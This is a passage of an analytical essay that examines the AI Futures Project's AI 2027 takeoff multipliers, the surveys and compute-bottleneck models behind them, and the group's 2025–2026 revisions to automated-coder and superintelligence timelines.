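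Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% as a working figure. At that pace, an SC would arrive in autumn 2027 rather than March. Some of the increase may come from their dropping some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, rather than from faster AI progress. They thought the chapter on coding automation in early 2026 had held up very well, but the mid-2026 chapter had not, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects.

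AI's effect on research speed scored poorly in both gradings. One grader, replying to a reader on Second Thoughts, discussed a score of just 17% for this measure. The score compares how fast the multiplier rose with how fast it rose in the scenario, and does not mean that the multiplier was 17% of the predicted size. The score was low mainly because the forecasters came to believe they had overestimated how much AI helped in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for its beginning.

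They changed their minds partly because of a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project told another reader that METR published the trial after the scenario came out. The low score is therefore partly a correction to an old guess, and is weaker evidence of how quickly AI became more useful during 2025. The correction still matters for the ladder because the scenario's rapid climb in 2027 depends on AI already substantially boosting research by the end of 2026.

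The scenario's multiplier for that date is 1.9. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding alone about twice as fast, which implies a smaller multiplier for research as a whole. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more favourable to the scenario. If AI alone made overall progress there 1.5 to 2 times faster, and software supplies half of normal progress, the multiplier would be between 2 and 3. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times faster, it would be at most 1.6.

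## AI 2027: how the multipliers were reached

AI 2027's takeoff supplement uses multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, which nobody has been able to test. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the first on guesses about how a company would use its chips if coding were almost free, and the others mainly on small surveys. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Because they lacked time, each chose some of the parameters alone. The result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's, although both find it plausible.

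### The coder: 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superhuman coders would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. The definition of a superhuman coder already requires 30-fold speed, and the extra copies and higher skill account for the rest. Research as a whole would speed up much less.

The largest gain comes from moving chips between projects. If a company today gave its best team all of its chips instead of the usual 20%, the team might go only 1.5 times faster, since the chips would have little to do while it wrote code. With code available almost at once, the same team could go about 5 times faster. The company could then concentrate its chips on whichever project mattered most at the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland combine this with four other effects:

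| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation: chips go to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments, and more research that needs few chips | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste: AIs find bugs before a run and stop failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments that test several variables at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity: copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

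Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives 5.8. A simulation in AI 2027 gives the same figure, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. AI 2027 lowers the estimate to 5 after weighing considerations the list leaves out. Superhuman coders could also build better training tasks and help a little with choosing experiments, which would raise the multiplier. But there may be unforeseen bottlenecks, and the same method gives an implausibly high multiplier for the next rung.

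Most of these gains come from using chips better, and few from the hours saved on coding. By Amdahl's law alone, making coding 100 times faster would make research 5 times faster only if coding took about 81% of the work. The estimate therefore assumes that a company would reorganise its research around much faster coding. It also assumes that the gains multiply, but some of them probably overlap. For example, a company that has already shrunk an experiment saves less chip time by stopping it early.

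### Four small surveys

The higher multipliers draw on four surveys with about 200 respondents in all, most of whom answered a single Twitter poll.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll | 185 people | How much faster would your research go with 10 times the compute? | 1.2 to 2 times, towards the high end |
| Slack poll | 6 AI safety researchers | How fast would it go with a tenth of the compute? | 60% of normal speed |
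| Authors' own survey, November 2024 to March 2025 | 8 friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | How much faster would research go if everyone were as good as the company's best, compared with its median? | 6.25 times, or 3.25 times from research taste alone |
| Interviews for another report, March 2024 | 5 current or former employees of frontier AI companies | How fast would AI progress be with 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times faster? | About 5 times the current pace, with answers from 1.5 to 20 |

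The small Slack poll had fewer respondents than answers, because one person gave separate answers for theoretical and experimental work and Kokotajlo and Lifland counted both. They call both polls informal and say only that such data are better than nothing. The eight friends are better placed to answer, since they have worked with both typical and outstanding researchers at leading companies. But friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland may share their outlook, and none of the eight has seen a company staffed only by its best people. The interviewees had to imagine an even less familiar situation, and their highest answer was 13 times their lowest. Samples like these might show whether a multiplier is closer to 3 or to 300, but they can't distinguish 15 from 40.

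### The researcher: 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in three ways. The first extended the list of effects used for the coder. They started with the coder's multiplier of 5 and multiplied it by gains from debugging, smaller experiments and flexible use of chips. They then multiplied by 2 to 8 for having far more AIs think about what to try, and by 1.5 to 5 for those AIs' better taste. After a larger discount for lack of diversity, the product was 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900.

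AI 2027 set this figure aside because it felt too high, and the interviews support that decision. When the five interviewees estimated each source of speed separately, their answers multiplied to about 14, nearly three times the 5 they gave when asked directly. People seem to overestimate a speed-up when they break it into many parts. But the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 comes from the same kind of breakdown, and AI 2027 kept it. If that multiplier is too high by the same proportion, it should be about 2.

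The second method starts with an imaginary company that replaces every employee with a digital copy working 30 times faster but buys no new chips. The company then has a thirtieth as much computing power as before for each hour that a copy works. To estimate how much this would slow the copies, Kokotajlo and Lifland began with the Slack poll's 60% for a tenth of the compute. They lowered it to 40% because frontier research needs more computing power than the respondents' work did.

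Kokotajlo and Lifland then had to extend the estimate from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. If every tenfold cut in compute reduces speed to 40% of its previous level, a thirtyfold cut equals log 30 / log 10, or about 1.48, tenfold cuts, and reduces speed to 0.4^1.48, or about 26%. They give this formula in a footnote but put the answer at 22%. With their figure, the copies make progress 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 times faster, which they round to 7, whereas the correct figure is about 7.7.

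The remaining steps turn these copies into SARs:

- The company has 30 times as many of them. Extra workers could watch experiments and analyse results more thoroughly, and they could pursue theory that needs few chips. By brainstorming such uses, the authors arrived at a factor of 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.
- Every SAR is as good as the best human researcher. The survey of friends gave 6.25 for replacing a wholly median staff with a wholly top one. A real company is already somewhere in between, so the authors counted half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.
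- The SARs are mostly copies of one another. The authors "wildly guess" a discount of between about 0.25 and 0.95, whose geometric midpoint is roughly one half.

Multiplying 7 by 3, by 2.5 and by about one half gives 26. With the arithmetic corrected, the answer is about 28, so the slip matters less than the adjustment from 60% to 40%. If AI 2027 had used the poll's 60%, the result would have been about 51, and the poll's lowest answer, 20%, would have given about 10. Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree over whether to count the fact that AIs don't sleep. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10, but Kokotajlo would keep it at 7.

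For the third method, Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the interviewees' figure of 5, because the interviewees were asked about all AI progress and software accounts for only about half of it. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for top-level skill and got 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

AI 2027 describes the close agreement between the second and third methods as surprising, and chooses 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends, so an error there would affect both equally. The third method also leaves out the second method's discount for lost diversity, although the interviewees imagined copies of many different colleagues and the SARs are mostly alike. With that discount, the third method would give about 12.

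### The upper rungs: 250 and 2,000

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the median and the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland count only the part of that gap due to research taste, a factor of 3.25, because SARs would already have all the engineering labour they could use. Applying this factor twice gives 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 for the SAR to 250 for the SIAR.

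Squaring the survey result magnifies any error in it. The SIAR's multiplier would be 100 if the friends' median had been 2, and 625 if it had been 5. The calculation also requires the benefits of better taste to continue well beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that talent among researchers shows no sign of levelling off at the top, and that the best human is probably not near the limit of what is possible. They think perfect experiment selection could be worth a factor of at least 1,000. These arguments make some improvement beyond the best human likely, but they provide little evidence about whether the next two steps would each be as valuable as the step from median to best.

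AI 2027 estimates that the advance from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is about 1.25 times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR. That would multiply speed by 10 to the power 1.25, or about 18. AI 2027 reduces this to 8 because returns should diminish, but gives no calculation for choosing 8. The multiplier for ASI is therefore 250 × 8, or 2,000. Without the reduction, it would be about 4,400.

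In AI 2027, the multiplier keeps rising and reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that they put little effort into this figure and that the story would be much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. They also find the concept hard to apply to values this high. If an AI makes a discovery that people could never have made, the multiplier for that discovery is infinite.

### From human years to months

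To turn the multipliers into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland combine them with the time that people would need to cross each gap unaided, which they put at 19 years from SAR to SIAR. At a constant multiplier of 25, this step would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months, but the simulation raises the multiplier exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds. If people would need *H* years and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*,

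calendar years = (*H* / *a*) × (1 − *a*/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

Going from SAR to SIAR, which would take 19 years of human research, takes 19/25 × 0.9 / ln 10, or about 0.3 years. Going from SIAR to ASI, which AI 2027 puts at 95 human years, takes 95/250 × 0.875 / ln 8, or about 0.16 years.

In AI 2027's typical case, humans alone would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the SAR, and AI speedup cuts this to 0.4 years. The 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR lowers the median to 0.3 years. The medians for the three gaps add up to about nine months, but AI 2027 forecasts about a year from coder to ASI because a long delay in any one gap delays the whole sequence.

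The 19 years come from an argument about accumulated effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the world will have done about 10 years' worth of research, at 2025 rates, when AI matches a median researcher at the company, and that people would need another 5 years to reach the SAR. That raises the total by half, to 15 years. The gap from the SAR to the SIAR is twice as large, so it requires two more such increases, to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years, which is 19 more than the SAR required. If the first step took 10 years instead of 5, the same reasoning would give 60 years instead of 19.

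The 80% interval for the SIAR gap runs from 2.3 to 380 human years, and the one for ASI runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000, although the authors think the top of the ASI range is probably too high. These intervals don't include uncertainty about the multipliers, which the simulation treats as known. Halving all the multipliers would double every calendar time.

The FutureSearch forecasters disagreed with Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly about the multipliers. Three of them estimated that people would need 11.5 years to get from SAR to SIAR, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but expected the step to take a full year with AI help. Dividing the first median by the second gives an average multiplier of about 12. The same rough calculation for Kokotajlo and Lifland gives more than 60.

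### A critique of the simulation

In mid-2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of AI 2027's modelling. It examines Lifland and Jurkovic's model of when the first superhuman coder will arrive, but not the multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000. However, research also speeds up exponentially in that model as AI improves, and the critic found a way to test this against the past.

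Running the formula backwards from 2025 gave a speed for 2022 of about 0.6, where 1 is the normal pace of progress. The critic took this to mean that AI research had become about 66% faster between 2022 and 2025, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The error affects the forecast, because when the critic removed AI's contribution to research speed from Lifland's version, the median date for a superhuman coder became about four years later.

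Other objections concern the growth of time horizons. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after a fixed number of years, however short it starts. The critic also fitted two curves to the same data almost equally well. By 2030, the horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. The critic argued that a model with many parameters can produce almost any date when there are only 11 data points.

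Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several parts of the write-up, but still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland defended the model's complexity, arguing that a forecast should include a best guess for every factor that matters, and challenged critics to produce a better model. The critic declined and recommended plans that would work under very different timelines. That is sensible advice, but anyone following it still needs a rough idea of how likely a fast takeoff is. The failed test against 2022 is the more useful part of the exchange, and the takeoff supplement includes no comparable check of its own curve.

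### Diminishing returns

Whether research keeps accelerating depends largely on a parameter called *r*, the number of times the value of AI labour doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research and chips are not a constraint. The second doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the first, but the AIs are now 2^*r* times as productive. If *r* is 2, the second doubling takes half as long as the first. If *r* is below 1, it takes longer, and progress slows.

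Kokotajlo and Lifland put *r* at about 4. They estimate that going from a median to a top researcher is worth a factor of about 5, or 2.3 doublings, and expect it to require a 50% increase in total research, or 0.6 of a doubling. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about 4. The figure therefore depends on the survey of eight friends and the guess of five years. If the guess were ten years, *r* would be 2.3.

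Tom Davidson, who builds economic models of AI takeoff, has lower estimates. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, his best guess was 2 in 2022 and later fell to 1.2. If the rest of their calculation stays the same, the difference has a large effect on the step from SAR to SIAR:

| Value of *r* | Time for people without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 19 years | 0.3 years |
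| 2 (Davidson, 2022) | 60 years | 0.9 years |
| 1.2 (Davidson, later) | About 200 years | 3.2 years |

On Davidson's later figure, the step would still take only a few years, but companies and governments would have far more time to react than they do in AI 2027. Davidson still considers rapid acceleration plausible. In 2023 he gave a 65% chance that software progress would become self-sustaining after full automation of AI research, and in later work he gave a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of AI progress into one.

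Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power today's algorithms need to match an older model. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also measure how much more computing power older algorithms would need to match a current model. That number could be far larger, or even infinite. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but they think doubling isn't enough. Their point is reasonable, but their number is much harder to measure than Davidson's because old algorithms are rarely run at a modern scale.

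In an Epoch AI article that Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss, Erdil and Barnett expect *r* to be near or below 1 once a model accounts for experiment compute and data. They argue that even if *r* started above 1, it would soon fall, and algorithmic efficiency would improve less than tenfold before the acceleration ended. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that both inputs matter but expect *r* to stay well above 1.

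### Amdahl's law and scarce compute

The coder's multiplier of 5 already allows for Amdahl's law. For higher rungs, Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on the reply described earlier, that AIs would choose better experiments. They add that AI-generated data could replace the slow collection of data from people. But an experiment that takes a week to run still takes a week when the researchers think 30 times faster, so the remaining objection is mostly about chips.

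Economists describe this problem with a formula called the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function. If *K* is computing power, *L* is research labour and both matter equally, the speed of progress is

*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ expresses how well labour can replace chips. If ρ is zero or above, enough labour can produce any speed, but if it is below zero, speed has a ceiling however much labour is added. Davidson sets out the consequences in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The last column of this table adds the formula's result for a workforce 900 times larger, equivalent to 30 times as many researchers working 30 times faster.

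| ρ | Maximum speed with today's chips | Speed with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 5 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 10 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 17 times |
| 0 | No limit | 30 times |

Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that a software-only takeoff would soon stall. If that value held for AI research, even the SAR's multiplier of 25 would be impossible. A multiplier of 250 requires a ρ above about −0.13, and 2,000 requires one above −0.09.

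Kokotajlo and Lifland don't use this formula, but their second method implies a ρ of about −0.06, since 900 times the labour produces 21 (7 × 3) times the speed before adjusting for skill and diversity. Davidson reports economic estimates from −1.2 to −0.15, so the SAR's multiplier assumes that labour can replace chips more easily than any of those estimates imply.

Davidson gives several reasons to expect AI research to be different. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Over longer periods ρ also seems to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms find new ways to use whatever they have in abundance. Firms may need decades for this, but Forethought suggests fast-thinking AIs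 might reorganise research in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments more than they need chips. More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments of a given quality on the same hardware. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and the number of those stays fixed. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past ten years, since training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is his best argument because it relies on the field's own history. It is less persuasive about a takeoff in which the chip supply stops growing, because total computing power rose enormously during those ten years.

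Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would probably not stop a takeoff early on, but it could after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training would grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware, the same gain that Aschenbrenner considers probable. His case is not independent of AI 2027, because one of his reasons for expecting smarter researchers to matter so much is the survey of eight friends.

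Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily AI companies can trade compute against researchers. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by buying far more compute per researcher, it can presumably substitute one for the other. Whitfill and Wu express the result as an elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and only in the second case is there a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve.

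The basic model gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and chips of 2.58, so labour could replace chips very easily. A second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. Taken literally, that would rule out even the coder's multiplier of 5.

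The data don't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of large experiments stayed constant, which could badly distort the second estimate. The basic model has better data, but its estimate changes more than it should when they account for the size of training runs. Both models also treat all researchers as equally skilled, so neither measures the benefit of better taste, on which the multiplier of 250 depends.

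Whitfill and Wu report that their results hold up in a series of checks, but one check weakens the optimistic result. When they calculate the price of compute differently, the elasticity in the basic model falls from 2.58 to 0.89. With chips and labour weighted equally, an elasticity of 0.89 would limit progress to roughly 300 times today's speed, enough for a SIAR's 250 but far below an ASI's 2,000. However, the standard error is about 0.10, so the true elasticity could easily be 1, at which there is no limit.

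## The AI Futures Model: coding, research taste and remote jobs

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, replaced that scenario's separate forecasts of timelines and takeoff with a single forecast, the AI Futures Model. It covers the path from present-day AI through automated coding and automated research to superintelligence. The group simulates this path many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to get a range of dates for each milestone. Some of the values come from data, but the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses and advises against trusting any such model completely.

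The model uses the same formulas throughout, but progress falls into three stages. It depends mainly on coding until AI can do all of the coding, then on research taste, and finally on how well AI can improve itself without people.

### Automating coding

The lowest rung is now the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. Under the group's definition, an AI qualifies if a present-day company with no human coders, using 5% of its computing power to run the AI, would work just as fast as the same company with its usual human coders and no AI.

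An AC is much easier to achieve than a superhuman coder (SC), which had to supply 30 agents for every human researcher, each 30 times faster than the company's best coder. An AC only has to do as much as the coders a company already employs, and it can be slower than they are if enough copies run within the 5%. With Lifland's parameters, the model put the AC in late 2030, about a year before the SC.

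The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader of the project's blog objected that no company faces this choice. Either option would probably ruin a company near the threshold, so nobody could settle a dispute about whether an AI had reached it. One of the forecasters accepted the criticism but said every alternative they had considered seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with its payroll. Both figures can be observed, but a company may spend heavily on AI that is useless without its engineers.

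To estimate when the AC will arrive, the group extended METR's time-horizon trend and guessed how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a coding staff. It then adjusted the trend down for a possible slowdown in the growth of chips, investment and staff, and up for AI's own contribution to research. The group also expects each doubling of the horizon to come sooner than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has in effect an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches.

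That last assumption has a large effect. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version of the model put the AC in about 2029. Steady doublings would have moved that date to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it had recently.

The forecasters also disagree about the horizon an AC would need. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was one year, measured at 80% success, while Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland attributed the difference partly to how reliable he thinks the AI must be, and partly to how they count the length of tasks that many people work on at once. Changing the horizon from one year to 125 delays the AC's forecast arrival only from October 2028 to December 2029. The longer horizon requires about seven more doublings, which would take 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. In the model they take 14 months because each doubling is shorter than the last. The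 disagreement therefore has little effect on the forecast date, provided that the trend does accelerate.

Kokotajlo has doubts about the measurements too. As he understands it, the people METR timed on the longer tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the shorter ones. Because of how METR fits its curves, a model can also improve on some tasks and end up with a shorter horizon. He thinks these flaws probably make little difference in practice. He worries more that long tasks are becoming so expensive to build that METR may have stopped measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would most need to know whether the trend was accelerating.

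### Automating research taste

The model's second stage starts once AI does all the coding and covers the time until there is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Using 1% of the company's computing power, a SAR must choose and interpret experiments as well as a human staff whose members are all as skilled as the company's top researcher. It must also qualify as an AC, with a further 5% for coding. The coding share is larger because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

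As with the coder, the group dropped the requirement for 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. AI 2027 estimated a multiplier of 25 for the older, stronger SAR, so that figure doesn't apply to the new definition.

The length of the second stage depends on how much research speeds up when coding is automated, how good the AC's taste already is, and how quickly taste improves. To estimate that rate of improvement, the group looked at how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on other measures. This evidence is indirect, and Lifland calls the rate by far the most important parameter for takeoff. In April his median for it was 2.1 on the model's scale and Kokotajlo's was 3.0. If Kokotajlo used Lifland's figure and changed nothing else, the time from AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) would rise from 1 year to 1.75 years.

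More direct evidence has begun to arrive. In August 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland raised his figure to 2.3 because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, reported that in the evaluation's preliminary results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks whose answers can be checked. Researchers often have to make judgements that can't be checked for months, so the result may overstate how close AI is to a SAR.

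### The upper rungs and the remote worker

Above the SAR, the group keeps AI 2027's rule that a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. It now measures the gap in standard deviations. The group imagines drawing an endless supply of researchers from the process that produced the company's staff, as if from parallel Earths, and finds the percentile an AI would reach among them. It then uses the normal distribution to convert that percentile into *s*, the number of standard deviations above the median. An AI is a SIAR when

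*s*(SIAR) − *s*(best) = 2 × [*s*(best) − *s*(median)].

Since *s* is zero for the median researcher, a SIAR must be three times as far above the median as the best researcher is. If the best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the SIAR must be 9.3 standard deviations above it, a level that about one person in 10²⁰ would reach. No real population is large enough to include such a person, so the definition needs the parallel Earths. The definition also sets a higher bar for a larger company, because the best of 1,000 people is usually further above the median than the best of 100.

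The ladder then moves from research to work in general. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or surpasses the leading human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". The AI Futures Model also specifies that a TED-AI placed in the present day could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. This figure responds to one reader's objection that the definition is useless without a meaning for "virtually".

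A TED-AI must be able to do any 10% of these jobs at once with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. An AI that only just met this standard could do about a fifth of remote jobs with all of the country's AI-relevant computing power, and would need almost five times that amount to do 95%. Most remote workers could therefore keep their jobs for some time after a TED-AI exists.

The preparation time also separates a TED-AI from Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker, which joins a company like a new hire. A TED-AI could presumably spend its three months collecting data about each job and training on that data. The definition allows a great deal of help, so an AI that meets it may still be hard for an ordinary employer to adopt.

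The remote-work test may also be easier to pass than the phrase "top-expert-dominating" suggests. Few remote jobs require a top expert, so an AI that did them only as well as the people who hold them now could arguably automate 95% of them. Such an AI could even pass the test while failing at frontier AI research, since AI researchers hold far fewer than 5% of remote jobs.

ASI has the same resources and the same three months but must meet a higher standard. In 95% of remote jobs, it must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. The group defines that median by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. Otherwise the standard would depend on how many people work in a profession and how good they are.

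The model tracks coding and research taste but has no separate measure of skill at accounting or law, so to predict a TED-AI the group converts an AI's research ability into general ability, a conversion it calls "very rough". There is some reason to expect research ability to come first. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a company with a SAR can use it to build better AIs and would soon have one that can do everything else. But the model assumes this order, so its results aren't evidence for it. If an AI learned to do most remote jobs while its research taste was still poor, the model would not show it.

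### The taste-only singularity

The time from SAR to ASI ranges from months to many years in the simulations. In some of them, the acceleration fades and the company needs more computing power to get further. The fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste, without more chips or better coding, makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last.

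Whether this happens depends on a race between two rates. An AI with better taste gets more from each experiment, and so improves itself faster. But as AI improves, further ideas become harder to find. Let *t* be the rate at which taste improves as AI advances, and *d* the rate at which ideas get harder to find. By the time better taste has doubled the speed of research, the work needed for another doubling has grown by a factor of 2^(*d*/*t*). The company does this work at twice the speed, so each doubling takes

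*b* = 2^(*d*/*t*) / 2 = 2^(*d*/*t* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *b* is below 1, progress accelerates, and if it is above 1, progress slows down.

In the model's median case, *d*/*t* is 0.315/0.248, or 1.27. The work grows 2.4-fold while research becomes only twice as fast, so *b* is about 1.2, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Small differences in *b* add up over many doublings. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months and that *b* never changes:

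| *b* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (AI 2027) | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 (median of the new model) | 15 months | 6.5 years |

The AI Futures Project is very unsure which row is right. In 38% of its simulations, successive doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The new median is higher mainly because the group now expects research taste to improve more slowly, based on the indirect evidence from other measures.

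A *b* of 1.2 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because in the full model the company keeps buying chips and gains a little more from coding. Simulations using Lifland's parameters gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% because he thought AI would also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out, and that companies would move towards research that needs fewer experiments.

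Early takeoffs also tend to be fast in the model. Among the simulations that reach an SC in 2027, 35% have a lower *b* than AI 2027's. Kokotajlo isn't sure this pattern is right, because if the AC takes longer to arrive, companies will have far more chips by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

### Why the coder moved three to five years later

With Lifland's median parameters, the old time-horizon model put the SC in January 2027 if doublings of the horizon sped up and in September 2028 if they didn't. The new model gives December 2031. The group breaks down the larger of the two differences as follows:

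| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the SC arrives | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute limits research | 1 year |

The two-year delay corrects a mistake in the old model, which assumed that an AI that doubled the pace of research would keep software improving twice as fast forever, even though ideas were getting harder to find. The forecasters hadn't noticed this assumption. The old model also overestimated the speedup from AIs halfway to the SC, partly because of a bug. This part of the forecast failed the critic's test against 2022, described earlier.

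The delay came more from these modelling changes than from new evidence, so it wasn't mainly a sign that AI progress had disappointed. About seven months of it came from time horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than the group had expected. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles made substantial errors in reporting the change.

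The forecasters' own predictions moved less than their model's. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median for the SC was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028. In December 2025, their medians for the AC were 2032 and late 2029. Both dates are about two years later, but this understates the shift because the AC is an easier milestone than the SC.

### Three revisions in 2026

By April 2026 most of that delay was gone. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, while their medians for TED-AI moved up by about a year and a half. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their assumed doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to cut the horizon he thought an AC would need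 from three years to one.

In August the group added two other ways to estimate when the AC will arrive. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the AC would arrive around May 2028.

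The AC's arrival date depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody knows precisely. If the uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure after a METR study, the same calculation would give spring 2030. If it were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic employees, the date would be autumn 2027. Different assumptions about time horizons can produce a wider range.

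A reader asked why a large uplift should imply that a company could dismiss its programmers. AI could make people 20 times faster and still be unable to finish anything without them. The full model partly avoids this problem because it includes a level of ability at which AI can do every coding task. But the forecasters had to assume that such a level exists, and the uplift figures can't show how far away it is.

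The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guessed how much a company with an AC would earn. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. I would give their agreement only a little weight, because the same people guessed the thresholds for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have favoured values that fitted their existing views.

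The August version also gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability, because it accounts for companies having to train a new model before they can benefit from a better algorithm. The group clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which earlier forecasts had left ambiguous.

The forecasts changed again in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR attributed about 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration in progress there to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 times faster, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4%.

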